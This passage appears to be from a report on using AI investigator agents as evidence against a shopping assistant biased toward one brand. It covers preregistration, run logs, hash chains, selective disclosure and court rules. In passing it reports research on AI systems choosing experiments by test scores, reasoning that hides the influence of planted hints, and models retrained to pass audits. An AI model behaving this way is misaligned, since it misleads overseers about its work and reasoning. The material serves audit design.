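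The delay is short, since someone who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days. Waiting without registering doesn't work, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one combination, and a researcher free to search would find it.

The evidence covers two yes-or-no tasks and 11 fairly ordinary combinations. A prompt optimised against many models at once might carry over more often. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF, another registry, makes every entry public after a set period. Neither measure would stop someone who spreads the entries across several registries or people.

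### When the target cannot be replaced

In those studies, the researcher can swap the language model for a newer one because it is the measuring instrument. Here the shopping assistant is what is being investigated, and a later version might no longer favour Brennick, so testing that version would answer a different question. Something other than the assistant therefore has to be new.

The regulator could register the instructions, tools, number of runs and decision rule, and then build the investigator agent on the first eligible model released afterwards. This stops the regulator from tuning the instructions until a particular agent gives the desired report. But the new agent's detection and false-alarm rates would have to be measured on control models before anyone could interpret its findings. If the developer of the shopping assistant also makes investigator models, the eligibility rule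 should exclude those models, since the developer could try them before release.

If the regulator has already found the ten kettle questions that make the target look biased and written them into the plan, a new investigator doesn't help, and the questions have to be new. A neutral person could write them after registration, or a registered program could generate them from a random seed that nobody knows yet, such as the numbers from a lottery draw a week later. Suppose the program writes 100 questions and the target has no preference. The target will still pick Brennick at least 60 times for about one seed in 35. A regulator who could choose the seed would therefore need about 35 private attempts to get a result that strong, but a public draw allows only one.

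The regulator could still run the program privately on thousands of seeds before registering it. This does no harm if the questions are fair, because the regulator learns only the target's average behaviour, which the test is meant to measure. But the regulator could also use those runs to choose a template that raises the average for an irrelevant reason, such as always giving the Brennick product a longer description. A random seed can't correct that bias, so the other side needs a chance to object to the program before the seed is drawn.

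The developer could also cheat here by reading the registered program and retraining the assistant to pass. To guard against this, someone independent has to hold a copy of the assistant before the plan becomes public. No published study appears to have tried any of these substitutes with an interpretability agent, so the only support for them is the reasoning above and the results of Thomas and colleagues on a simpler task.

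### What the plan contains

Vaccaro's template calls for exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and limits on tokens and retries. If another language model will score the answers, the plan includes that model's version and prompt. Researchers also specify how they will handle refusals and malformed answers, since they could otherwise drop or retry inconvenient ones. A plan may have stages if it includes the rule for moving between them from the start. For example, the regulator could commit to using harder comparisons if the target picks the cheaper product more than 90% of the time. If the plan promises a check on several models or prompts, the researchers have to list them all beforehand and report every result.

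A complete plan can still commit someone to a bad method. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, discusses people who ask an AI system in plain language to estimate the effect of a policy, without checking whether their data suit the method. She proposes that they complete an "analysis contract" before the AI runs anything. It has three conditions:

- **Method and data.** The analyst writes down what the method requires. An unmet requirement either stops the analysis, calls for an extra check, or leads to further requirements.
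- **Data audit.** The analyst checks the actual data against that list, starting with a plot of the raw data.
- **Prior commitment.** The analyst names one main analysis, the results that would make it untrustworthy, and what the report will disclose whatever happens.

For the shopping assistant, the first condition might require that a sparse autoencoder was trained on this version of the model, and the second would require checking this. Under the third, the regulator could commit to distrusting its own finding if control models chose Brennick just as often.

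Ashton argues that AI-assisted analysis leaves no audit trail by default. In an invented example, an analyst uses AI to estimate whether a new approval rule reduced medical scans. The first attempt gives a 3% reduction, which isn't statistically significant. The analyst then asks the AI to adjust for age and sex, then to leave out emergency scans, then to keep only continuously insured patients. Each change seems like an improvement, and the analyst reports the final result, a 9% reduction with a p-value of 0.01. Ashton says the AI doesn't retain earlier attempts across prompts, and the first three are recorded only if the analyst chose to save them.

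The software that runs an investigator agent usually saves a transcript of each run. Miao and colleagues could calculate their m-value only because every agent had logged its 100 analyses. What happens between runs tends to go unrecorded, as when a staff member reads a disappointing report, rewrites the instructions and starts again. These decisions have to be logged separately, because the transcripts cover only what happens within each run.

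Ashton has not tested the contract in a working organisation, and her cases are composites. She warns that an analyst can ask the AI whether the data meet the requirements and get a confident yes, because the question encourages that answer. She therefore wants a check by someone who doesn't report to whoever commissioned the analysis.

### What belongs in a run log

The short checklist for feature explanations described earlier has one entry for the number of draws, but a log needs far more than that to let an opponent reconstruct an agent's investigation.

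| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Run number | Place in one numbered series that includes pilot runs; start and end times |
| Models | Exact versions of the investigator, the target and any model that helps or judges; a hash of the weights where available, otherwise the service and date |
| Prompts | Full text of all instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders, plus any documents the agent could read |
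| Sampling | Temperature, random seeds, and limits on tokens, turns and retries |
| Tool settings | Layer, threshold, example prompts, steering strength and software version |
| Calls | Every tool call, both as the agent proposed it and as the software ran it |
| Outputs | The complete result of every call, including errors and refusals |
| Hypotheses | Each hypothesis the agent wrote down, its tests, and the point at which the agent dropped it |
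| Ending | Whether the run finished, crashed, ran out of budget or was stopped; who stopped it and what they had seen |
| People | Every edit, hint, approval or restart by a person |
| After the run | Pooling, scoring and exclusions, with the rule for each |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar record for agents that operate software. The record lists proposed actions separately from the commands that ran, because the two can differ and the outcome of a dispute may depend on the difference. It also covers which sources the agent had read, which version of each tool it used, and which other agent had given it the task.

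Crashed and stopped runs need their own field because omitting them is an easy way to hide results. Suppose the regulator starts ten runs, stops six that seem unproductive, and reports two hits in four. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier (13% and 5%), two hits in four have a likelihood ratio of 5.7. If the six stopped runs would have produced no hits, the correct figure is two hits in ten, with a ratio of 3.3. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a run that has found nothing after an hour looks like a waste of money.

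Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs help a reviewer. They studied two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Both systems chose what to report partly on the basis of final test scores, which researchers should not use for selection. In one test, The AI Scientist v2 received sets of five experiments in which the one with the worst training results had the best test score. It chose that experiment 49% of the time, but never when the experiment's test score was also the worst.

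The team then built 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model to tell them apart. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the paper, logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. For selection after seeing the results, it caught 32% of the faulty cases from the paper alone and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones. Adding the logs and code raised detection to 67%, with false alarms at 27%. This increased the likelihood ratio of an accusation from 1.3 to 2.5, but a reviewer that wrongly flags about a quarter of sound cases can't settle a dispute. The reviewer was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. But the researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and those may be easier to spot than faults that arise naturally.

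### Extracting the choices from many runs

Someone with fifty logs has to find where the runs made different choices. *ForkSCOPE* does this for data analyses, without a predefined list of choices. A language model assigns every line of each analysis script to a decision or to routine work, such as loading files, and links each decision to any sentence in the report that mentions it. The system then merges different wordings of the same action into one "option".

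Next, the system groups rival options into "forks". Two options are alternatives at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script, and belong to different forks otherwise. The system also separates options that occur together in two or more scripts, since real alternatives seldom would. A person decides the doubtful cases, and each entry links to the lines of code behind it.

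*ForkSCOPE* examined 204 of the AI analyses of football referees from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, along with 19 human ones. It extracted 3,946 decisions and sorted them into 777 options at 317 forks, 17 of which were both common and contested. The choice of method for calculating the estimate's uncertainty best predicted whether an AI analysis declared the referees biased. All the analysed forks together predicted only about 29% of the variation in that verdict.

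Reports were a poor substitute for code. From the reports alone, the system could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. The last figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading.

The team measured accuracy mostly as consistency. Two complete, independent builds agreed closely on the options, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Forks were less stable. Ten repetitions of the grouping step on identical input agreed at only 0.62 and produced about 281 to 317 forks. Common forks were much more stable, since all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one build also appeared in the other. Three team members also labelled samples without seeing the system's answers, to compare its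 output with human judgement. For each of the 19 pairs that both builds had called the same option, most of the labellers agreed. They also found forks that combined two decisions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

Given these results, *ForkSCOPE* is useful for finding the main choices but unreliable for counting rare ones. The exercise cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. Nobody has reported using it on interpretability runs, where tool calls would replace the script as its input. It would need the full log of those calls, because a final script doesn't contain the hypotheses an agent tried and dropped. The system's viewer hides which direction each option pushes the result, so that people judge the options on their merits. That would also be a sensible rule when a regulator and a developer have to agree on settings before a test.

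### Hashes and timestamps

A log is little use as evidence if its owner could have edited it. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, can reveal edits. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The regulator can hash a log when the run ends and send only the hash to an outside timestamping service. Months later, the developer can hash the log it receives and compare the two strings. If they match, nobody has altered the log since the timestamp.

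To protect a long record as it grows, software can chain the entries. The hash of entry i is

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1}),

where H is the hash function, e_i is the entry and h_{i−1} is the hash before it. Altering an early entry changes every later hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues also combine the entries in batches, so that the owner can prove that one entry belongs to the record without revealing the others, and they publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain.

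They tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 events in ten places. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later link to break. Adding batching caught those changes too. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the whole history, which was exposed only by publishing the hashes externally. That worked in all ten cases. The full system added about 48 microseconds per event, and the team estimated that publication would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network.

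A blockchain is probably unnecessary for most regulatory disputes, because a regulator could name a timestamping authority in its rules. Blockchains are useful when the parties can't agree on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an ordinary timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper if the parties can agree on one.

A timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the log is true, because someone could invent a transcript and hash it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If an action bypasses the recorder, no later check will reveal it.

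The same applies to whole runs. The regulator could make twenty runs, keep a complete, timestamped log of each, and hand over only the log of the one hit. Linking all the runs in one numbered chain helps, because removing run 7 would then break the link to run 8. But this can show only that nothing is missing from that chain. The regulator could still keep a second chain or make some runs on a computer with no recorder.

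### Showing that nobody hid a run

Evidence that no other runs took place has to come from control over something every run needs, such as access to the target. If the regulator can reach the shopping assistant only through a gateway that an independent party operates, the gateway can count the questions. Suppose a run takes about 2,000 questions, the gateway counted 6,100, and the logs of three runs account for 6,050. The remaining 50 questions are too few for a fourth complete run. However, the count misses any questions asked outside the gateway, and the regulator's staff could also question the public version of the assistant from their phones.

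A custodian of the target model could also withhold access from the regulator's agent until the plan is registered. Researchers who reuse existing datasets face a similar problem, since they may have looked at the data before writing their plan. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes recording access to datasets as a library records loans, so that researchers can show that they registered first. Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues describe such a system, built with a research database program, in *Establishing a low-threshold data checkout system using REDCap*.

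Another control is to run the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of exactly which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes loading the model, the test program and the test data into such hardware and publishing the signed results in a public registry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that if the program is secret, the signature proves that a particular program ran, but outsiders can't tell what it does. The survey proposes having the program audited and tying the audit to the program's hash. The hardware could also number its runs, but the count would not include runs on other machines.

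All these controls work much better on the regulator than on the developer. The developer trained the assistant, so it had access before any register opened, and it can copy the weights to any computer it owns. No gateway or log can show that it didn't run an investigator agent a thousand times and keep only the clean reports.

The more promising approach is to prevent developers from using hidden runs to select a favourable result. An independent laboratory could run a registered agent a fixed number of times on a frozen copy of the target, with a public seed drawn after registration, and publish the result whichever side it favours. A developer could still do a thousand private runs to estimate roughly how likely it was to lose, but it could not change the draw. If the rules allowed, it could also decline a test it expected to lose.

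### Where logs fall short

Complete logs are too long for most people to read. Anthropic's automated audit lost evidence of sabotage when it condensed about 2,100 transcripts into one report, and a developer could similarly hide an unfavorable run by handing over every log. Logs are easier to search when each kind of event has its own field. In a planted test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for one type of safety check returned 79 events, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only that one. They wrote both the test and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

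An agent's written reasoning is the part of a log that people most want to read, but it can be misleading. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that keeps only the agent's closing explanation would lose most of these acknowledgements. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is scored, as three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues planted no hints and also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a model's decision.

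Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. That goes too far for a dispute about an investigator agent, because the reasoning is often the only place where an abandoned hypothesis appears. Readers should also count hypotheses from the tool calls. If the agent questioned the target about eight product categories, it tested eight hypotheses, regardless of what it wrote about them. With a full log, someone who suspects that customer complaints in the instructions led to the finding can also restart the run from a saved point without the complaints and see how often the conclusion changes, which is a better check than reading the log.

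Both sides have reason to withhold entries because a developer's logs may contain trade secrets and a regulator's may include the names of people who complained. The flight recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so its owner can reveal three events out of a thousand and prove that they are genuine. But in an adversarial case, an owner who chooses which three to reveal is still reporting selectively, so the other side, or an expert bound to secrecy, has to choose them.

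A log may outlast the models it describes. Vaccaro recommends archiving all inputs and outputs because a hosted model's behaviour can change even under a fixed version name. The *ForkSCOPE* team found that a model name can start to point to a newer model, and began recording which version had answered. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of the models in The AI Scientist v2 after the provider retired it in August 2025. After such a change, the log is still evidence of what one run did, but nobody can rerun the agent to measure how often it would do the same. The custodian would therefore have to keep the target available until the dispute is over. The investigator model must also remain available, which favours one with downloadable weights, even if a hosted model would be more capable.

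## What the parties to a dispute would have to disclose

If the regulator takes the shopping assistant's developer to court, each side can demand much of the other's evidence. But no current rule in the United States or the European Union expressly requires a party to disclose how many times it ran an investigator agent. Whether a court learns the number depends largely on who did the runs and whether that person testifies.

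### Expert evidence in US federal courts

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Rulemakers added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been letting the jury decide whether these requirements were met (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

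The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* made trial judges the gatekeepers for scientific evidence, responsible for examining an expert's methodology, according to the law review article *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation*. A judge may consider the method's known or potential error rate, among other factors.

An investigator agent has two error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses, and neither applies to a finding that someone selected from several runs. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per run, a regulator who makes twenty runs and presents any hit will accuse an innocent target 64% of the time. An expert who told the judge that the error rate was 5% would be describing a single run, but the judge needs the error rate for the whole process, from the first run to the presentation of the finding in court.

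### A proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on an AI tool, but there is a gap for witnesses who aren't experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Someone on the regulator's staff could likewise present a printout of the agent's report on Brennick without knowing anything about the agent's false-alarm rate.

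Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to the timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took comments until February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then held back the new text so that technology experts could examine it in the autumn.

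*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. No version of Rule 707 is therefore law as of December 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

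The explanatory note that Furman published with the revised draft is still the best guide to what American rulemakers would want to know. It suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually reject the evidence unless an expert can show a low error rate, for example through validation studies. That would apply to most investigator agents, since nobody can fully explain why a language model wrote one hypothesis and not another. Whether a judge admitted their findings would therefore depend on how the agents performed on tests with known answers. The note does not list the number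 of runs among the things judges should consider.

### What the other side can find out

In a federal civil case, a testifying expert's written report has to include the facts and data the expert considered, and the other side can question the expert under oath before trial. Since 2010 the rules have protected drafts of that report, but courts have still ordered testifying experts to hand over their notes (Schachtman Law, 2015). Run logs that an expert read look more like data than drafts, so the developer would have a good argument for seeing them.

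The rules protect non-testifying experts much more strongly. Under Civil Rule 26(b)(4)(D), a party ordinarily can't discover the facts known or opinions held by an expert whom the other side hired but won't call. One exception covers "exceptional circumstances" in which the party can't practicably get the same information elsewhere. Gelbach cites a federal court in Louisiana that counted shopping for experts as such a circumstance and one in Alabama that refused to. Courts also disagree on whether the rule protects the identities of these experts.

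That exception may help less than it seems to in a dispute over an agent. A developer that holds the target model can run the agent itself, so it would struggle to claim that it can't get an opinion on the same subject. But rerunning the agent can't show how many runs the regulator made.

The protection mirrors the work-product doctrine, which dates to the 1947 Supreme Court case *Hickman v. Taylor* and shields material that lawyers prepare for litigation. It exists because a lawyer who had to give every unwelcome answer to the opponent would ask fewer questions, and the client would be worse off.

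### Expert mining

Gelbach compares two ways a plaintiff could get a favourable soil test. Suppose the soil is clean and a test wrongly reports contamination 5% of the time. A plaintiff who pays for 15 tests has a 54% chance of at least one false positive. If one expert did all 15 and testified about only one, the defendant could uncover this in questioning, and the judge could exclude the testimony under Rule 702 because repeating a test until it gives the desired answer isn't a reliable application of any method. In expert mining, the plaintiff instead hires 15 experts for one test each and calls only the one with the positive result. The probabilities are the same, but the defendant may never hear of the other 14 tests.

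Mining is usually easier for the defendant. In Gelbach's example, the test detects real contamination 75% of the time, so ten tests of contaminated soil give the defendant at least one clean result 94% of the time. In his model, when the stakes are high enough and nobody has to disclose anything, each side keeps hiring experts until one gets a favorable result, so the court learns nothing from either side's testimony.

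With an investigator agent, one person can do the mining. For example, the regulator's lawyers hire a consulting engineer, who runs the agent forty times and gives them the two logs with hits. They pass one log to a second expert, who testifies and truthfully discloses that it is all she considered. Rule 26(b)(4)(D) protects the engineer. The developer's lawyers can do the same with a clean run, and at a 13% detection rate they will probably get one on the first attempt.

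Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, disputed the comparison with soil tests. Every new human expert has to learn the case, and the expert and the lawyers each charge hundreds of dollars an hour, so few parties can afford to hire fifteen experts. Lawyers also rarely choose experts at random, because they know which ones lean their way and pick one of those first.

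Agents weaken the first objection, because another run costs little more than another soil test, but the second still applies in full. A party can choose an underlying model, a set of tools or a briefing that tends to give the answer it wants, and then truthfully report a single run. The court therefore needs the number of runs and all the instructions and settings, including those the party tried and dropped.

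Robertson also objected that Gelbach's calculations require known rates of false positives and false negatives. For most human experts, nobody has enough cases with known answers to measure these rates, so Robertson concluded that the calculations would hold in a "vanishingly small set of cases". Investigator agents could be among them, because researchers can build target models with and without a brand preference. But by Robertson's account, a measured error rate is accurate only for the particular expert, case and context, so these control models have to resemble the shopping assistant.

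The judge and economist Richard Posner proposed that lawyers disclose every expert they had approached. Gelbach shows that this would reduce mining but not end it, because mixed results can still help the side that commissioned them. With a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, one positive and one negative test together lower the probability that the soil is clean from 50% to 23%. Similarly, for the weak agent in the worked example, one hit and one clean run together have a likelihood ratio of 2.4, so a regulator whose first run was clean could gain from a second run even if it had to disclose both.

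To end mining altogether, courts would have to admit only the first expert's testimony. Gelbach doubts this would be an improvement, because more opinions make a decision more accurate as long as the court knows about all of them. If an agent misses 87% of real cases, admitting only its first run would discard nearly all the evidence that repetition can provide, so courts should want many runs and disclosure of every one.

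### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can get information without a lawsuit. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into products. Under Article 91 it can request the technical documentation these companies must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. For models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act, the documentation includes evaluation methods and results. The Commission could therefore ask a provider for a count of every agent run on a model. Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

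Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing.

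A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds a small protection against selected examples. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples show what is typical but would often miss a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a hundred, so the code also calls for any transcripts that matter to the assessment of a risk.

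These powers would help only indirectly with Brennick. They apply to the provider of the underlying model, but usually not to a retailer that only builds an assistant on it. Favouring a kettle brand doesn't in itself breach the duties on general-purpose models, so a consumer regulator would have to base its case on another law. The Act gives companies procedural rights, such as a chance to respond before an adverse decision, but it doesn't explicitly require the Commission's evaluators to disclose all the runs they made, even though a public authority that wants to make its case can also report selectively.

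### Whether to disclose every run

The basic argument for full disclosure is that a court can't judge how strong a hit is without knowing how many runs it took to get it. *Multiple Testing in Litigation* compares a p-value to a product whose warranty is void once someone has chosen the question by searching the data.

Disclosure would also help the opponent challenge the agent's output. The draft note to Rule 707 observes that a jury can't watch a lawyer cross-examine an AI system, and suggests that the opponent might instead attack the output by showing earlier inconsistencies. Clean runs of the same agent on the same target are such inconsistencies, but the opponent can use them only if it knows they exist. Honest parties would benefit too, because a regulator who made only one run currently has no good way to prove it.

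Trade secrets are the most common objection to disclosure and one of the easier ones to answer. A full log may contain the developer's confidential instructions to the assistant or details of the assistant's internal workings. American courts can already restrict who sees such material and accept it under seal, and the AI Act has its own confidentiality rules. The tally of runs and results contains no trade secret in any case, since a developer could publish that four of its thirty runs were hits without revealing anything about how its model works.

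Work-product protection is harder to set aside. The regulator's early runs show which suspicions its lawyers had and which they gave up, and the developer's show where its lawyers think the model is weak. If each side had to disclose all of its runs to the other, both would have reason to avoid looking closely at their own cases. This is a good argument against a rule that covers every run ever made, but a much weaker one for exempting a party that asks the court to rely on an agent's report.

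The cost objection applies more to reading the logs than to producing them, and it affects the two sides unequally. A developer can give a small regulator more transcripts than it can read. Well-funded defendants already have an advantage in hiring experts. Granato, Callister and Pang found in *Expert Asymmetry* that defence experts in securities cases were more prestigious than the plaintiffs' and cost at least 36% more per hour. They see this as a reason for courts to appoint more experts.

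The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could deter testing. Suppose an honest developer runs the agent ten times on its own model before release. Even if the model has no preference, there is a 40% chance that at least one run will report one, and that report would look terrible in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to test. Customers would then be left with defects that testing would have found.

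A duty to test removes that choice, and the AI Act imposes one on providers of models with systemic risk. Most developers of shopping assistants have no such duty. In their case, it would help if courts followed this arithmetic and treated one hit in ten runs as very weak evidence. A developer has less to fear from disclosing a hit if it can also disclose the other nine runs and the false-alarm rate.

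### Middle courses

Robertson proposes a compromise in which a litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary picks a qualified expert who doesn't know which side is paying. If the opinion is unfavorable, the litigant can keep it private and use an ordinary expert instead. But a litigant who presents a blinded opinion has to disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the question. Robertson cites laboratory experiments in which mock jurors found blinded experts more credible, which gives litigants a reason to accept this condition.

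Applied to agents, the condition would let a party keep its runs private until it relies on an agent's finding. It would then have to disclose all its runs on the same target and question. This would protect a developer's routine tests and allow a regulator to explore. But a developer with damaging private runs could keep them hidden by offering no agent findings of its own and only attacking the regulator's evidence. A court might accept this in order to encourage developers to test, provided that the regulator can get its own access to the model.

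Blinding is also easier with an agent than with a human expert, who may guess who is paying from how a question is worded. An agent has only the information in its instructions and what it finds, so an intermediary can give it a neutral brief and remove the parties' names from its files.

Sealed logs would address most concerns about secrecy. Each side would file its complete logs with the court and publish only the tally, and an expert bound to confidentiality would read the logs for the opponent. Gelbach suggested a related use of sealed filings, in which a party whose experts had all reached the same conclusion could show this privately to the judge. The judge could then stop the opponent from using the number of experts to discredit the one who testified.

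Gelbach also accepts that a party can have an innocent reason for hiring a second expert, such as a badly written report from the first. Similarly, a party might run an agent again because the first run crashed or a tool broke. One option he considers is to presume that a party with several experts was mining unless it can show otherwise. A court could presume the same when run numbers are missing from a log.

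These disclosures rely on honesty. Gelbach observes that much of the American discovery system does too, and that lawyers have a reputation to protect because they appear before the same courts repeatedly. This is less reassuring for agents, because a rejected human expert sends an invoice and may tell others about the work, whereas a deleted run leaves no witness.

For that reason, the most convincing evidence would come from a neutral examiner, such as the independent laboratory suggested earlier. US courts can appoint such an expert under Rule 706, though Gelbach notes that they rarely do. The Commission could do something similar through its power to appoint independent experts.

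### A protocol for the Brennick case

The following protocol illustrates how these pieces could fit together. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody has tested it. The disputed claim is that the shopping assistant favors Brennick over equivalent products, and the court has appointed a neutral laboratory that holds a frozen copy of the model.

The parties first agree on a decision rule, because the laboratory will have to measure its error rate. Suppose they want less than a 0.5% chance of accusing an innocent target, and assume a false-alarm rate of 5% per run and independent runs. The binomial formula gives these results.

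| Rule | Detection rate of one run | Accuses an innocent target | Catches a real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hits in 20 runs | 13% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 12 hits in 100 runs | 13% | 0.4% | 66% |
| 4 hits in 10 runs | 42% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 5 hits in 20 runs | 42% | 0.3% | 97% |

With the weak agent, twenty runs are almost useless. The rule protects innocent developers well, but it also clears about eight in nine models that do prefer Brennick. A hundred runs raise the detection rate to 66% if the parties also lower the share of runs that must be hits. If they kept the same share, 25 hits in 100, they would detect a real preference in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

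A stronger agent helps more than extra runs do. The 42% in the table is the rate Anthropic's agent reached with pooling, used here as the single-run rate of a better agent. Ten runs of that agent do as well as a hundred of the weak one. Twenty runs also make a clean verdict informative, because they would miss a guilty target only 3% of the time. The parties would still have to measure the better agent's false alarms, because an agent can get more hits by accusing more often.

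These figures would be wrong if runs on the same target were correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 and hit rates that follow the beta distribution used earlier, the weak agent's five-in-twenty rule would flag about 8% of innocent targets instead of 0.3%, and would flag 22% of guilty ones. Calculation can't rule out such a correlation, so the laboratory has to measure it.

### Calibration on 59 control models

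The laboratory trains control versions of the assistant from the same base model, using shop conversations with no favoured brand, and checks that each control picks Brennick about half the time in matched comparisons. It then carries out the full procedure on every control, doing twenty runs and counting the hits. All the runs on one control together count as a single test of the rule.

Suppose the rule flags none of them. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent tests would be 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 tests and 4.8% for 59. The laboratory therefore needs at least 59 tests, all without a false alarm, to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To claim a rate below 1% at the same confidence, it would need 299.

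The 19 controls mentioned earlier are enough only to show that this target stands out from its controls at the usual 5% level. The 59 controls provide evidence of how often the rule accuses innocent models of this kind, which is closer to the error rate considered under *Daubert*. The weak agent with correlated runs, which accuses 8% of innocent models, would have less than a 1% chance of testing all 59 without accusing any.

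A good agent can also fail. One with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would get through 59 controls without a false alarm only 55% of the time. To allow for this, the parties could agree in advance to use 93 controls and accept one false alarm. This test supports the same claim, and the good agent would pass it 76% of the time. The parties must not switch to it after seeing a false alarm. The regulator also may not adjust its agent and try again without reporting the failure, because even an agent with a 5% false-alarm rate has an even chance of passing all 59 controls at least once in 14 attempts.

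The laboratory also plants a brand preference in 30 other models, strong in some and faint in others, and the rule detects 27 of them. Its detection rate on such models is then between 73% and 98%. With the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate in their ranges, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 15 (0.73/0.05). The rates in the table would give this agent a ratio in the hundreds, but confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would take about a thousand clean controls, so the court should use the smaller figure. For the weak agent, the same method gives a ratio of about 2, even if its 11% detection rate were known exactly.

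### Registration and the final runs

The parties now register the claim, the agent's version and instructions, the number of runs, the threshold of five, and what happens if a run crashes. Each run must end with a yes or no on whether the target prefers any brand and, if so, which one, so that an agent can't list ten suspicions and get credit for the one that was right. The instructions state that some models have a preference and some don't, and omit Brennick's name and the customers' complaints.

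The laboratory makes the twenty runs on the frozen target. It removes anything that identifies the model from the reports and mixes them with reports on the controls and the planted models, so the scorer doesn't know which reports decide the case.

If seven of the twenty runs name Brennick, the rule is met and the regulator's case goes forward. If only four do, the protocol ends without a finding, and the regulator cannot ask for five more runs or a lower threshold. With independent runs of the stronger agent, the likelihood ratio is 1.9 for exactly four hits and 26 for exactly five, so the threshold falls where the evidence changes from nearly neutral to fairly strong.

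### Independent confirmation

A second team that took no part in the runs writes 1,000 new pairs of equivalent products and randomizes the order within each pair. The registered plan counts the preference as confirmed if the target picks Brennick at least 550 times and more often than any of the 59 controls. A target with no preference would reach 550 less than once in a thousand attempts. The comparison with the controls guards against pairs that accidentally make Brennick's products look better.

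The target picks Brennick 584 times and the highest control picks it 531 times, so the finding is confirmed. If the target had picked Brennick 530 times, the court could have rejected a strong preference but not a slight one, because a model that chooses Brennick 52% of the time would reach the threshold in only about 3% of such tests.

For a claim this simple, the confirmation is more useful than the twenty runs, and a regulator that already knew what to ask could go straight to it. The calibrated runs matter when nobody knows beforehand what to ask. For example, if the assistant favoured Brennick only with customers who mentioned a rival's product, an agent would have to find that trigger before anyone could test it. If the regulator alleged that the developer trained the preference in deliberately, the 1,000 pairs would show what the model does but not why, so the court would need other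 evidence, such as the developer's training records.

### What each side files

| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
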